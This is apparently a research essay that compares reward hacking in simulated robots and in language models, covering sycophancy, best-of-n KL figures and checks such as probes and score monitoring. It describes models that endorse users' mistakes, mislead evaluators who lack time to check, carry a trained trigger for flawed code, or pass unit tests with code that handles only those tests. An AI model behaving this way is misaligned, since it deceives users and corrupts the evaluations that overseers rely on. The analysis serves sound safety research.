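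People who rate a chatbot's advice before they know its outcome face a similar problem to people who judge clips that end too early, such as the one of the car speeding towards a wall. Learning the outcome helps only if it reveals the mistake. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the product, so they couldn't use their later ratings to penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

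### How close the likeness is

The evidence linking these effects to those in control agents varies in strength. In some cases researchers have measured the same quantity in both. In others, the effects share a formula or only resemble each other.

| Mechanism | Control agents | Language models | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited view of the labeller | A camera hides depth, or a log hides errors | Evaluators lack time to check an argument | Same mathematics. Wen and colleagues measured approval and accuracy, but nobody has published such figures for the robot hand |
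| Spurious cues | Joint speed, contact or the colour of a cube | Length, tone or agreement | Mostly analogy. In both fields, researchers can test whether accuracy falls when the cue no longer matches the labels |
| Distribution shift | New positions and movements | Answers unlike those in the comparisons | Same mathematics. The error bound applies to both, but the usual KL measurements cover different things |
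| Search strength | A planner favours its top-scoring plans more strongly | Selection from more answers, or longer training | Same measurement. Researchers have plotted true reward against the square root of the KL divergence in both |
| Episode length | A constant in the reward favours long or short runs | One score per answer, so a constant has no effect | Weak analogy. A preference for long answers has a different cause |

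The effects of search strength are the most similar, but the numbers for language models don't carry over to agents. Choosing the best of 256 answers gives a KL divergence of $\log 256 - 255/256$, or about 4.5. A planner that chooses this way at each of 150 steps can reach a total of about 680 over a run. Its behaviour may therefore be much further from the reference policy, although each decision uses the same amount of search.

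The wrong-drawer failures and sycophancy share a formula, and in both studies the average scores of different behaviours helped to predict which ones optimisation would increase. Like the robot, a language model could improve overall while its side effect grew, becoming more helpful but endorsing more mistakes.

### Which checks carry over

For language models, it works well to group the starting policy's behaviour by outcome and compare the groups' average scores. Shapira and colleagues compared answers that endorsed the user's view with answers that corrected it, which required no further training. The method still requires someone to suspect beforehand that the scores favour agreement.

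Divergence is easier to measure in a language model than in a robot. A language model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so developers can estimate the KL divergence without the separate classifier that Tien and colleagues needed. Stress-testing a reward model is also easier, because developers can select the highest-scoring of thousands of answers before training any policy. People still have to judge the selected answers, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest they would need enough time to check them.

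Two rewards are easier to compare when each answer gets one score, because potential shaping can then only add a constant for each prompt, and subtracting the average score for that prompt removes it. Developers still need a trustworthy reward to compare against. Methods that depend on a simulator, such as moving the wrong drawer back before scoring the images, have no obvious equivalent for an essay.

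Umer and colleagues' three scores provide a warning sign even when the true reward is unknown. Their program tracks how much each score contributes to the differences between sampled answers. If one score starts to dominate, the program reduces its weight and strengthens the KL penalty. After five passes through the data, the larger model's win rate was 8.65 points higher with this correction than without it. However, the program can't detect a fault that affects a quality none of the scores measures.

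Examining the policy's internal activity has been less successful. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. It had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when given a trigger, but it did no better than chance at detecting the misleading answers produced by ordinary preference training.

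### What small agents can and can't show

The main advantage of control tasks is that the true reward can be a fact about the simulation, such as how far a robot has run. Researchers can calculate it at every stage and repeat the experiment many times. This let Tien and colleagues distinguish a bad reward model from a failure to maximise it. With language models, Gao and colleagues had to use another reward model as the true reward, and they point out that two reward models may make related mistakes.

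Some language tasks also have known answers, as Wen and colleagues' experiments show. But developers rely most on preferences for advice, style and long conversations, which usually have no known answers.

There are strong reasons not to generalise from small agents to language models. Many of the robots' reward models were small networks trained from scratch. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before it is trained on comparisons, so it may avoid mistakes that a small network makes. The effect of reward model size also differs between the two fields. Larger reward models reliably helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, but in Tien and colleagues' they sometimes made a robot perform worse.

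Experiments with small agents also can't reveal failures that require understanding people. The reaching robot, for example, couldn't invent a quotation to support a false claim. Gao and colleagues similarly considered their own language models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for more capable systems.

I think experiments with small agents provide good evidence that a mechanism exists and are useful for testing explanations of it. They are a poor guide to how often it will occur in a language model, and a remedy that works on HalfCheetah still needs testing on text.

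### Agents trained on checkable rewards

Much recent training of language-model agents doesn't use learned preferences as its main reward. Umer and colleagues say the field has split into two largely separate tracks, one based on checks such as unit tests and the other on preferences.

If a coding agent passes its tests by writing code that handles only those tests, the immediate fault is in the tests. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of fault a specification failure. A learned reward that favours agreement is different, because it can accurately reflect what labellers preferred. Both cases fit the everyday meaning of reward hacking, but better labels would address only the learned reward.

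Wen and colleagues draw a related distinction between behaviour that arises from ordinary training and behaviour that researchers deliberately encourage. They place *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) in the second group because Denison and colleagues designed its flawed rewards to lead models towards known kinds of misbehaviour.

Developers often use both kinds of reward on the same model, so the fact that a model had some preference training doesn't show that it caused a particular incident. The source has to identify the reward involved and ideally compare it with an alternative. Luo and colleagues made this comparison for the drawer by training the same starting policy twice, once on a learned score and once on a direct measure of completion. A similar experiment with a language-model agent could show how much of its misbehaviour comes from the learned reward.
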